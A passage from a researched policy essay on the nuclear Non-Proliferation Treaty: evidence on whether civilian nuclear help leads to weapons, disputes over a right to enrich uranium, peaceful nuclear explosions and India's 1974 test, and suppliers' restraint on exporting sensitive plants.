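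Adjusting for more factors can hide part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. For example, a reactor purchase might lead to more nuclear agreements, which might make a weapons programme easier. Adjusting for the agreements would then hide that part of the reactor's effect. Miller left agreements and NPT membership out of the main analysis for this reason, which should have made it easier to find that reactors raise the risk of a weapons programme.

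### Starting a programme and finishing a bomb

Civilian nuclear help could tempt a government to start a weapons programme, or it could help an existing one succeed. Kroenig's evidence is about the second effect. Three of the nine states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000 (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

China, Israel and Pakistan received substantial help. The Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, and gave it a weapon design. China gave Pakistan a weapon design, highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working. Iraq, by contrast, spent the 1980s trying one enrichment method after another without producing a bomb.

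These cases differ greatly from the peaceful-use bargain, however. None of the three recipients belonged to the NPT at the time, and a supplier that hands over a bomb design is not sharing civilian technology. Kroenig lists nine other recipients of sensitive assistance, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, and none of them had a bomb by 2000, though North Korea got one later. Kroenig's figures are good evidence that sensitive assistance makes a bomb easier to build, but they don't show how often an inspected enrichment or reprocessing plant would lead to one.

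Power reactors seem to make much less difference to success. Of the nine states that Miller counts as having an energy programme when their weapons effort ended, or in 2017 if it might still have been under way, four acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. This small difference depends partly on how Miller classifies North Korea, where a foreign consortium briefly worked on power reactors in the early 2000s. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50% for states with a programme and about 29% for those without. When Miller used other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, the states with energy programmes mostly did no better than the rest.

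This fits the technology, because a power reactor's plutonium cannot be used in a bomb until someone reprocesses the spent fuel. A state that has already received help with reprocessing or enrichment has completed one of the hardest steps in making a bomb.

### Reactors as a source of outside pressure

Miller explains the weak link by arguing that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, and that the two effects roughly cancel. Some evidence supports the political part. In years when a state was seeking nuclear weapons, the United States had sanctions against it 29% of the time if it had a nuclear energy programme and 9% of the time if it did not. Miller also examined sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes. They underestimated the state's progress in 15% of cases where it had power reactors built or under construction, and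 in 52% of cases where it had none.

The agencies assessed states with reactors accurately about as often as states without them, and overestimated the progress of those with reactors nearly half the time. But even an exaggerated fear of a weapons programme can bring early pressure on a state.

Sweden's civilian nuclear programme ended up constraining its military one. Sweden originally meant to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its energy programme. But it relied on the United States for the heavy water its reactors needed, and using that water for a bomb would have gone against the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors burning American enriched uranium made more financial sense, even though these would come with American inspections.

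Taiwan and South Korea launched nuclear energy programmes in the 1970s, shortly after starting weapons programmes. They gave up the weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because they feared losing their nuclear supplies. Most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Both governments also feared losing American military protection, so it is hard to say how much the fuel mattered by itself. Miller describes the examples as easy cases for the theory, since all three countries were allies or friends of the United States.

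The pressure has often failed. South Africa used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that made the material for its weapons, and India and Pakistan justified fuel-making facilities in the same way. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it put other interests first. It never threatened France, which designed reactors that could make both electricity and plutonium for bombs.

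It may also be weaker in future. In 2017 American companies had export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Miller argues that the United States could use trade, finance and military aid instead, and could press other suppliers to cut off a customer. But the historical figures come from a period when the United States had much more control over the nuclear market.

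### Whether the treaty itself makes a difference

Most states that joined the NPT had no plans to build a bomb, so the treaty may have made no difference to whether they built one. This is the selection problem again, but here it makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

Brown and Kaplow found no significant difference between members and non-members after adjusting for other factors, though they warned that they had not modelled why states join. In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for how inclined each state was to join, and concluded that members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is the better test of the treaty, but researchers have to estimate that inclination, and a government can have private reasons that no data set records. Fuhrmann's two findings are compatible, since civilian help could raise the risk while a promise not to build weapons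 lowers it.

### What the studies support together

The evidence that civilian nuclear help contributes to proliferation is strongest for sensitive technology, and it holds up when researchers compare only states that were already seeking weapons. The evidence on training, uranium projects and general co-operation also suggests a link, but is more open to the objection that states already interested in weapons sought the help. Nobody has shown a clear effect for power reactors alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* similarly calls the near-term proliferation threat from reactor transfers "far from clear".

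The bargain's premise therefore looks reasonable for a power reactor that runs on imported fuel under inspection, but much more doubtful for enrichment and reprocessing. Suppliers have some reason to treat such reactors differently from enrichment and reprocessing technology, whatever the treaty entitles a state to build.

All these studies count weapons programmes or weapons, so a state that builds an enrichment plant and stops there appears as a non-proliferation success, although it has come much closer to a bomb. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes.

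## Whether "peaceful purposes" includes making nuclear fuel

Governments have never agreed on whether the NPT entitles a state to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They often treat three separate claims as one: that a non-nuclear-weapon state may make its own fuel without breaking the treaty, that it has a right to do so which other states must not obstruct, and that other states must also supply the technology. Each claim needs its own argument. Anyone may open a bakery, for example, but competitors may still try to take its customers, and nobody has to lend it an oven.

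Iran makes all three claims in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper it submitted ahead of the 2026 Review Conference. Goodman takes a middle position. Robert Zarate's chapter in the collection Sokolski edited gives the narrowest reading.

| Position | May a state make fuel? | Does it have a right to? | Must others supply the technology? |
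|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | Yes, to a complete national fuel cycle | Yes, suppliers must drop their restrictions |
| Goodman | Generally, under safeguards | No explicit right | No |
| Zarate | Only if it is economic, poses little proliferation risk and inspectors can safeguard it effectively | Only on the same conditions | No |

### Whether the treaty allows it

The treaty's wording suggests that "peaceful purposes" includes making nuclear fuel. Article III lets parties send non-nuclear-weapon states equipment for the "processing, use or production of special fissionable material" for peaceful purposes, as long as safeguards apply. Special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Drafters who meant to ban enrichment and reprocessing plants would probably not have used this phrase, although it also covers reactors, which produce plutonium.

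The drafting history supports the same reading. A 1965 Soviet draft would have barred non-nuclear states from manufacturing nuclear weapons or preparing to manufacture them. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She thought that a ban on the final step alone would come too late, but that investigating politicians' early ideas and laboratory research would be difficult and intrusive. The final text bans manufacture and does not mention preparation.

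According to Shaker, Switzerland told the American and Soviet co-chairmen in November 1967 that it did not take "manufacture" to cover enrichment or plutonium extraction for civil purposes. American officials told other governments during the negotiations that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and they told the US Senate the same in 1968.

Zarate bases the narrower reading on three qualifications to the right in Article IV. States must exercise it "without discrimination", which Zarate connects to the preamble's promise to share the benefits of nuclear technology rather than the technology itself. They must also conform to Articles I and II and, by implication, to the safeguards in Article III. Zarate compares making fuel to using nuclear explosions for civil works, where the treaty denies non-nuclear-weapon states the explosive device but promises them any benefits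 from its use. By the same logic, suppliers could provide reactor fuel but withhold the plants that make it.

The comparison also counts against Zarate, because the drafters expressly banned civil explosives but not fuel-making. No article makes the right depend on profit, and most research reactors would fail such a test. The argument about safeguards is better, because large reprocessing plants are hard to audit. But Article III requires states to accept safeguards, and it does not withdraw permission where safeguards work badly. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all made nuclear fuel under inspection, and other parties have generally accepted this.

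*Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong* (Sokolski, 2026) gives a different history, in which several developing countries proposed in 1967 that the treaty guarantee access to the entire fuel cycle. The negotiators refused, and the Swedish, British and Burmese delegates explained that making fuel was too close to making bombs to count as peaceful.

The speeches that Zarate quotes from those three countries don't support this. They date from 1962 and 1966, so they cannot be replies to amendments proposed in 1967. The British delegate was discussing how to control the material in warheads, and Myrdal was asking where to draw a line. Only the Burmese delegate argued that promising not to make weapons would in effect mean no longer producing fissionable material. Burma clearly held the strict view, but the negotiators did not write it into the treaty.

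### Whether there is a right to it

Iran argues that the right in Article IV covers every stage of the fuel cycle, and the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, have repeatedly endorsed this view. Iran's best evidence is that the parties agreed, in the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 Review Conferences, to respect each country's choices and fuel-cycle policies. In April 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna went further, writing in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* that any measure hampering this right, even partly, "materially breaches the Treaty".

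Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, replies on his website, New Paradigms Forum, that the right applies to "research, production and use" of nuclear energy, not to any particular technology. But producing nuclear energy requires fuel, so the phrase could well include making fuel.

The opening words of Article IV, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right, matter more. They stop anyone from using the NPT to take away a freedom that states already had, but they don't create a new duty for other states not to interfere. They also don't limit any powers those states have from other sources. Goodman gives the example of the UN Security Council, which restricted nuclear activities in Iraq, North Korea and Iran under the UN Charter. The word "inalienable" also hasn't prevented states from giving up fuel-making by agreement, as the United Arab Emirates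 did in a 2009 treaty with the United States.

The Review Conference documents also support Iran's position less than they appear to. Zarate points out that the 2000 conference, and a non-aligned summit in 2006, said states exercise the right in conformity with Article III, the safeguards article, as well as Articles I and II. A state that breaks its safeguards agreement therefore weakens its claim to the right. Iran's 2024 paper asks the parties to declare that no party's rights should be limited because of "allegations of non-compliance", which is hard to reconcile with that condition. Under Goodman's rule, safeguarded activities are presumed peaceful until the state diverts material or works in secret.

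American officials have been inconsistent about whether the treaty includes a right to make nuclear fuel. Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni argue that it does not in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* (2025), but Sokolski complains that senior officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly conceded one to Iran. In *NPT Article IV*, Ford (2005) told that year's Review Conference, on behalf of the Bush administration, only that the treaty was silent on such a right. Sokolski later told Congress that Ford had probably wanted to deny the right explicitly but could not get the wording approved. By April 2026, according to Sokolski, the US representative was calling Iran's right "imaginary".

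Most of the evidence supports only a weak right to enrich uranium. A state does not break the treaty by enriching under safeguards for a civilian purpose, but other states may still try to talk it out of enriching, refuse to trade with it or offer it a better alternative.

### Whether others must supply it

Iran calls restrictions on nuclear transfers a "clear and gross violation" of Article IV and wants suppliers to lift them for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This is the weakest of the three claims, because the negotiators refused to promise anyone a particular technology.

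In an article republished by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Sokolski writes that Mexico proposed to guarantee access to the "entire fuel cycle". But in the text Shaker quotes, Mexico's proposed duty to contribute covers "the production, industries, and other applications of nuclear energy" and does not mention the fuel cycle. Spain's request for information on all reactor and fuel technology came closer to covering it. Both proposals concerned what suppliers owed others, so we can infer little from their failure about what a state may build for itself.

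Non-nuclear-weapon states tried again at a conference of their own in September 1968, two months after the NPT opened for signature. Spain's delegate argued that keeping enrichment methods secret went against the spirit of Article IV. Switzerland proposed a resolution calling for effective access to advanced technology, including enrichment, but settled for a much weaker one that invited the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA regularly what they might be able to declassify. Governments that believed they had won a legal claim to enrichment technology would probably not have accepted such a weak resolution.

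### Two ways to define "peaceful"

Even if the treaty allows fuel-making, the purpose must be peaceful, and the treaty does not define "peaceful." One approach is to judge by the object, so that a power reactor is peaceful and a bomb part is not. Another is to judge by intent, so that the same enrichment plant is peaceful if its owner wants reactor fuel but not if its owner wants a bomb.

William Foster, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and took part in the negotiations, gave an influential answer to the Senate in 1968. He was explaining what Article II means by "manufacture". The United States thought a complete definition impossible, so he offered some guidance, now known as the Foster criteria:

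- Facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance".
- Building a prototype explosive would count as manufacture, and so would making parts with no other use.
- Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle the question.
- Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would not break Article II if safeguards applied. Nor would reactors fuelled with plutonium, or research on plutonium metal.

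Foster relied mainly on intent, but judged things useful only in a bomb by what they were. He allowed a great deal, even research on plutonium metal, which can be made into weapon parts within days. His permission to stockpile is somewhat circular, because it covers only a "peaceful" programme, and governments are usually arguing about whether the programme is peaceful.

In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton points out that people usually quote Foster without the passage on permitted activities. Acton doubts that anyone can determine peaceful intent in practice, and accepts that one paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles the law. Goodman gives such American statements more weight because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together and jointly decided how to answer other countries' amendments.

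### Uranium with no evident civilian use

By 2025 Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60%, far above what power reactors need. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) said Iran had "no credible, conceivable civilian justification" for this stockpile.

A definition based on the object has trouble with a state that enriches uranium to 60%. Uranium at that level is not a weapon, and the treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so the state could go to 90% and still have only material. Governments could agree to treat everything above 20% as non-peaceful, but that would rule out research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium. It would also allow a state to stockpile tonnes of uranium at 4%, with most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade already done.

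The intent test works better at first, because the lack of a civilian use is evidence of purpose. Ford listed similar warning signs at the 2005 conference, including undeclared sites, purchases through front companies, efforts to deceive inspectors, and a programme that makes little sense for civilian purposes but a lot of sense for weapons.

But a government can have other reasons to enrich uranium. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, describes Iran's enrichment as a protest and a negotiating tactic after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. A government might also want the option of a bomb without having decided to build one. Foster asked whether the purpose was to acquire an explosive, and in either case the government might not have that purpose yet. Such enrichment is hard to call peaceful, so Article IV may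 not protect it, but it may not amount to manufacture under Article II either.

Eldon Greenberg, a lawyer who advised the Nuclear Control Institute, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing a state's intentions. If an activity carries a great risk of proliferation, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be reliably safeguarded, Greenberg would presume that it is for weapons unless the state shows otherwise. This test is more practical than either definition alone, although governments would still disagree about what counts as a reasonable justification.

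### Submarine fuel

Naval reactors, which the treaty permits, are a military use that involves no explosive. Article III requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, so the IAEA's model safeguards agreement has a procedure for nuclear material used in what it calls "non-peaceful activities":

1. The state tells the IAEA what it plans. It confirms that the use breaks no promise to keep the material in peaceful use, such as one made to a supplier, and that the material will not go into a weapon.
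2. The two sides agree, as far as possible, on when or in what circumstances safeguards will stop.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total amount and composition of the exempt material.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the timing and the reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or see classified details of it.

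Two countries have plans that would test these rules. Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United States and Britain. Their reactors will arrive sealed, containing weapon-grade uranium, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil is building a submarine to run on low-enriched uranium, which it can make itself. Brazil and Argentina's joint safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" for such fuel.

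Australia's material looks more worrying than Brazil's or even Iran's, but Australia would have to cut open a reactor and chemically process the fuel to get at the uranium, and it has no plant for doing so. Brazil's fuel is further from weapon grade, but Brazil has the technology to enrich it. A definition based on the object would therefore also have to consider the owner's other facilities.

"Peaceful" could mean non-military or merely non-aggressive. In *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, Jonas and Braunstein (2018) write that the United States has long preferred the second meaning. They argue that it should stop counting naval fuel and depleted uranium, which armies use in tank armour and armour-piercing shells, as peaceful uses. That would fit the IAEA's own wording without making nuclear-powered submarines illegal. Governments tend to choose the reading that suits them. Iran, which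 reads Article IV very generously for its own programme, told the 2026 Review Conference that the AUKUS submarine pact was an actual case of proliferation.

The non-aggressive reading is easy to abuse, since nearly every government describes its navy as defensive. But even the stricter reading leaves a loophole, because the safeguards exemption is for non-peaceful uses. A government that wanted bomb material could announce a submarine programme, enrich uranium to 90% for the reactor and ask the IAEA to suspend safeguards on the fuel. It would have a lawful explanation for each step, and inspectors would have trouble checking whether the uranium was still in the submarine.

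## Peaceful nuclear explosions and India's 1974 test

Like naval reactors, nuclear explosions for civilian work made it harder to separate peaceful from military uses. In the 1960s, many governments expected to use them for jobs such as digging canals and releasing natural gas. The NPT's negotiators decided that a non-nuclear-weapon state could not have a nuclear explosive for any purpose. India, which never joined the treaty, tested one in 1974 and called the test peaceful.

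### What the explosions were for

Nuclear explosives appealed to engineers because they pack a lot of energy into a small space. Shaker gives the example of a 25-kiloton device, which fits down a borehole less than a metre wide, while the equivalent 25,000 tonnes of TNT would need a chamber 30 metres across. Near the surface, such an explosion throws out rock and leaves a crater, which could become a harbour or part of a canal. Deep underground, it leaves a cavity surrounded by cracked rock, which can store fuel or let trapped gas flow out.

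The US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop these uses. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts twelve American field experiments, six that made craters and six deep underground. The largest, in Nevada in 1962, yielded 104 kilotons and left a crater roughly 400 metres across. The planners' biggest ambition was a new sea-level canal through Central America, but digging it could have displaced about 30,000 people. The commission studying the canal reported in 1970, and work on nuclear excavation ended soon afterwards as public concern about radioactivity grew.

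The gas experiments came closer to commercial use. Between 1967 and 1973, the government and private companies set off explosions in three gas fields where the rock was too dense for ordinary wells to produce much gas. All three experiments produced significantly more gas than nearby conventional wells. The gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Engineers expected it to add less than 1% to people's natural radiation exposure, but few customers were likely to accept any increase. Making the industry profitable would also have required explosions in hundreds of wells. The programme ended in 1977.

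The Soviet programme was about ten times as large, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988.

| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Sending shock waves through the Earth's crust to map it | 39 |
| Making underground storage cavities | 25 |
| Increasing the flow of oil and gas | 21 |
| Producing heavy elements | 13 |
| Digging reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 |
| Putting out gas-well fires | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

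The first of these explosions, in January 1965, had a yield of 140 kilotons and blew a crater 408 metres across in the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan. The crater later filled with water. About a fifth of the radioactive products escaped into the air, and American and Japanese monitors detected some over Japan. The United States complained, because the 1963 test ban treaty forbids explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. Soviet planners also wanted to use several hundred nuclear explosives to dig a canal towards the Volga, but got no further than experiments.

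Each superpower had reason to suspect the other's civilian programme. In 1958, a Soviet delegate called Plowshare a "cover" for continued weapons testing. Later, the Soviet Union set off three explosions on a plateau near the Caspian Sea, officially to study how to make reservoirs, but never reported using the craters to hold water. According to unconfirmed newspaper reports, the real aim was to find a site for very large weapons tests, and Nordyke thinks this would fit the history of Soviet testing.

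### Why the ban covered every nuclear explosive

The United States raised the issue at the NPT negotiations in August 1966, arguing that a state could not learn to set off a civilian nuclear explosion without also learning to set off a bomb. The August 1967 draft therefore banned "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. The 1963 test ban had set a precedent. An American draft of that treaty would have allowed peaceful explosions under controls, but the Soviet Union rejected the controls, so the final text restricted peaceful explosions in the same way as weapons tests.

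India and Brazil objected. India's delegate pointed out that Switzerland did not make cars but would hardly sign away its right to make them. Brazil's delegate offered a more detailed case:

- A state can build a nuclear weapon without testing it, so a ban on explosions would not stop the spread of weapons.
- A state that had mastered civilian explosions would still need several more steps to make a usable weapon.
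- Asking peaceful countries to give up nuclear explosives was like asking them to give up conventional explosives for industry.
- Developing countries might need nuclear explosives for canals, oil and gas, and would otherwise depend on the nuclear powers.

The first point is true, but it shows only that a ban on explosions would not be enough by itself. The second is stronger, because an aircraft could not carry a bulky device built for the bottom of a shaft. But the physics and the weapon material are among the hardest parts of making a bomb, and a state with a working civilian explosive would already have both. The comparison with conventional explosives leaves out the difference in scale, since a single nuclear device can destroy a city. Only India supported Brazil's amendments.

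Foster, speaking for the United States, said the ban would apply unless someone invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon. Italy and Japan said the ban should lapse if that happened. Shaker doubted that anyone could ever build such a device.

Article V was meant to compensate states for giving up these explosives. Nuclear-weapon states could carry out civilian explosions for other members, under international observation and at a price that excluded research costs. The supplier would keep control of the device, so the customer would get a canal or a gas well without possessing an explosive. Mexico proposed obliging the nuclear-weapon states to provide the service, but Britain objected that this might force it to develop a technology it did not want. The final text instead requires every party to take "appropriate measures" to make any benefits available.

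### Why nobody used Article V

A few projects got as far as preliminary studies. Egypt considered using nuclear explosives to help channel Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a low-lying part of its Western Desert, and generate electricity as the water fell. The United States discussed blasting a harbour in Western Australia. Senator William Fulbright found this "a little odd" because Australia had not yet signed the NPT. American officials replied that the harbour would be an experiment for their own research programme, not a service under the treaty.

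Governments also disagreed about which states should qualify for peaceful nuclear explosion services. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to tie the services to the NPT. Mexico wanted to include any state that had formally renounced nuclear weapons, while Brazil and India wanted the services open to every member of the IAEA. At the 1975 Review Conference, few delegations were ready to abandon the idea.

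According to Sokolski, no state ever applied for peaceful nuclear explosion services, and none offered them. He says this was because conventional explosives were cheaper once the cost of cleaning up radioactive debris was included, and because other governments suspected India and Russia of using the peaceful label to hide weapons tests.

The first reason is convincing for canals and harbours, which also faced a legal obstacle. An American cratering test in 1968 released radioactivity that monitoring stations detected in Canada, and a large canal project would have had trouble complying with the 1963 treaty. But Sokolski goes too far in concluding that there were "no benefits to share". Soviet ministries put five of the applications into industrial use, including gas storage and seismic mapping. They operated in a planned economy with little public scrutiny, though, so their choices are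 weak evidence of whether a private customer would have paid for the same service.

### India's reactor and its contracts

India obtained the plutonium for its 1974 explosion through civilian aid. In April 1956, Canada agreed to supply a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. The agreement limited the reactor to "peaceful purposes", according to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The reactor, which India named CIRUS, started up in 1960.

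The safeguards were weak, as the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes. The IAEA did not yet exist when Canada agreed to sell the reactor. In a letter on fuel supply, which the Archive also published, Canada and India promised to use any plutonium made from Canadian material only for peaceful purposes. But India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and check the fuel once a year, though Canada could request a joint audit.

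Neither supplier's contract defined "peaceful purposes", and the American Plowshare program began the year after the contracts were signed. India could therefore argue that an explosion for mining was peaceful in the same sense as the Plowshare experiments.

Both suppliers rejected this reading before the test. In September 1970, the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi that using plutonium from American-assisted reactors in any explosive would break the terms of supply (State Department, 1970). American diplomats told India this in November, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

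India was open about its interest in such explosions. Its defence minister told parliament in 1972 that scientists were studying how to conduct them underground. Foreign governments could not tell whether India had decided to go ahead. In August 1972, American intelligence agencies put the chances at "roughly even". George Perkovich, who has studied the Indian programme closely, thinks work on the main components had begun that spring.

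### The test and the reactions

India exploded the device underground in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. Its foreign secretary telephoned the American embassy to say that India was "absolutely opposed to military uses" and saw large possibilities for nuclear explosions in mining, according to a cable from Schneider, the deputy head of the embassy. The following year, India presented the results to an IAEA panel on peaceful nuclear explosions.

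India had no obligations under the NPT, so the test did not violate it. If India had been a member, it would have broken Article II by making the device, whatever its purpose. The dispute was about the supply contracts. In another cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) wrote that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, as Washington assumed, "we have a problem". He added that the Indians disagreed with the American interpretation.

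India's reading fits the literal wording of the 1956 contracts. It is harder to defend after the suppliers explained what they meant, because India then kept using their equipment for a purpose they had expressly ruled out. However, one party normally cannot change a contract just by announcing its own interpretation, and India had openly rejected the suppliers' interpretation. The suppliers had a good case that India broke the spirit of the agreements, but the contracts were too vague to establish a clear breach.

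Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union supplied them instead. The United States responded more quietly. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote the day after the test that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction", because this would antagonise India without achieving anything (Kissinger 1974). Most of the American restrictions came after Congress tightened export law in 1978. The main suppliers also formed a group to co-ordinate their export rules, and in 2008 the group exempted India from the central condition of those rules.

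Some Indian scientists later stopped calling the 1974 test peaceful. In 1997, Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, told the Press Trust of India that it had been a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful". A background paper by the United Nations (2000) records that India announced its 1998 nuclear tests without calling them peaceful.

Ramanna's remark is strong evidence about the device but weaker evidence about what the government wanted in 1974. Historians still disagree about whether the test was part of a plan for an arsenal or mainly served domestic and foreign policy, according to *The Imagined Arsenal*, a Wilson Center working paper. In 1972, State Department analysts thought India's strongest motive might be the status of a nuclear power. A peaceful explosion could give India much of that status without the political drawbacks of declaring itself a weapon state.

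### How governments gave up the category

Argentina and Brazil kept the option of peaceful nuclear explosions open for longer. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, allows such explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". But it defines a nuclear weapon by whether its characteristics are suited to war. Brazil concluded that it could build and use civilian explosives itself, and Argentina took a similar view. Mexico, which had led the negotiations, replied that a state would first have to prove that its device could not serve as a weapon. Experts agreed that this was impossible, so the permission had no practical effect for the time being.

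Argentina and Brazil accepted in a 1991 joint agreement that nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one, and they renounced both for as long as that remained true. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

The United States and the Soviet Union had faced the same problem with each other. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, which would have meant little if either side could set off a larger explosion and call it civilian. Their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions therefore applied the same limit to each explosion. A group of explosions could total up to 1.5 megatons, but only if the other side could identify and measure each one. The treaty also required a peaceful application, but in practice it separated civilian explosions from weapons tests largely by location, because civilian ones had to take place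 outside the declared weapons test sites.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned all nuclear explosions. China had asked for an exception for peaceful ones, but the negotiators offered only a procedure for reconsidering the question later. Any change would need consensus and would have to rule out military benefits. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the treaty has not taken effect, so its ban is not yet binding as treaty law.

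NPT members nevertheless used the test ban treaty to close off Article V. In the NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000), they agreed to interpret the article "in the light of" that treaty. The article's promise is still in the NPT, but no government now expects anyone to fulfil it.

Sokolski sees this as a model for Article IV. He argues that if members could reinterpret one promise of civilian benefits once it proved dangerous and unprofitable, they could do the same with the supposed right to make nuclear fuel. This is legally possible, but the political conditions are very different. By 2000, nobody was running a civilian explosion programme or had a customer for one. Most of the world's power reactors run on enriched uranium, and several non-nuclear-weapon states have enrichment plants they intend to keep.

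### Two identical devices

Suppose a state builds two identical plutonium explosives, one for its military and one for digging a canal. An inspector who examined both could not tell which was which. The state could use the civilian device as a weapon without converting it, whereas plutonium metal would first have to be made into an explosive device.

The state might be sincere about the canal, but its next government would inherit a finished nuclear explosive and might not share that intent. A rule based on intent would have to work for as long as the device existed.

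Civilian nuclear explosives differed somewhat from weapons, many of which would make poor excavation tools. Plowshare's designers spent years developing excavation devices that released much less radioactivity. But these cleaner devices could still destroy a city, and almost any excavation device could be used as a weapon.

Changing who holds a nuclear explosive does more to limit proliferation than changing its design. If a nuclear-weapon state brings the device to a canal project, guards it and detonates it, the country receiving the service never possesses a weapon. Article V was sensible in this respect, although countries turned out not to want the service.

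The same test is less conclusive for two identical enrichment plants. Inspectors can check for decades that the civilian plant makes only reactor fuel, and its owner would need time to switch to making anything else. Inspectors could check a civilian explosive only before it was used, when it would be no different from a bomb in storage.

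## Suppliers' restraint on enrichment and reprocessing technology

Since the late 1970s, most countries able to export enrichment or reprocessing plants have declined to, although the NPT allows such sales under safeguards. These countries sell reactors and fuel fairly freely. Their restraint on enrichment and reprocessing is voluntary, and governments have changed the policy several times.

### How the suppliers organised

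According to Goodman, a committee of exporters began working out in 1971 which equipment Article III allowed them to sell only under safeguards, and published its list in 1974. The committee did not consider whether a safeguarded sale was wise, and France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States brought France, the Soviet Union and other exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they agreed on guidelines in 1977. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1978) records that their governments sent the guidelines to the IAEA on 11 January 1978 and that the IAEA published them that February.

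The guidelines called for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling sensitive technology but did not specify which buyers to refuse. The wording was nearly the same in the version the IAEA (2003) published 25 years later. A supplier that sold an enrichment or reprocessing plant was supposed to encourage the buyer to let the supplier or several countries take part in it, rather than keep it purely national.

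The guidelines' vagueness was partly a compromise. France and West Germany had signed contracts for sensitive plants before the guidelines existed, and neither wanted a rule that those contracts would violate.

| Buyer | Seller and plant | What happened to the sale | What the buyer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | France, reprocessing | South Korea cancelled it in 1976 | Gave up its weapons programme and ran its reactors on imported fuel |
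| Pakistan | France, reprocessing | France stopped work in 1978, after handing over most of the plans | Enriched uranium instead, and built a bomb |
| Brazil | West Germany, enrichment and reprocessing, with up to eight reactors | It went ahead, but produced only one finished reactor and no commercial fuel-making plant | Developed centrifuges in a secret naval programme outside safeguards |

The United States opposed the sales to South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil. It had the most influence over South Korea, an ally that also needed American loans to build reactors. Pakistan had less to lose, and by the time France withdrew, it already had another route to a bomb. West Germany refused to cancel its contract with Brazil, but the enrichment method it supplied, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, used too much electricity to be competitive. France announced in 1976 that it would sign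 no more contracts to export reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in 1977.

### Buying parts instead of plants

Pakistan's other route was through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistani buyers then ordered components one at a time from European firms. Many of these, such as the electrical inverters that control a centrifuge's speed, also had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the suppliers' list.

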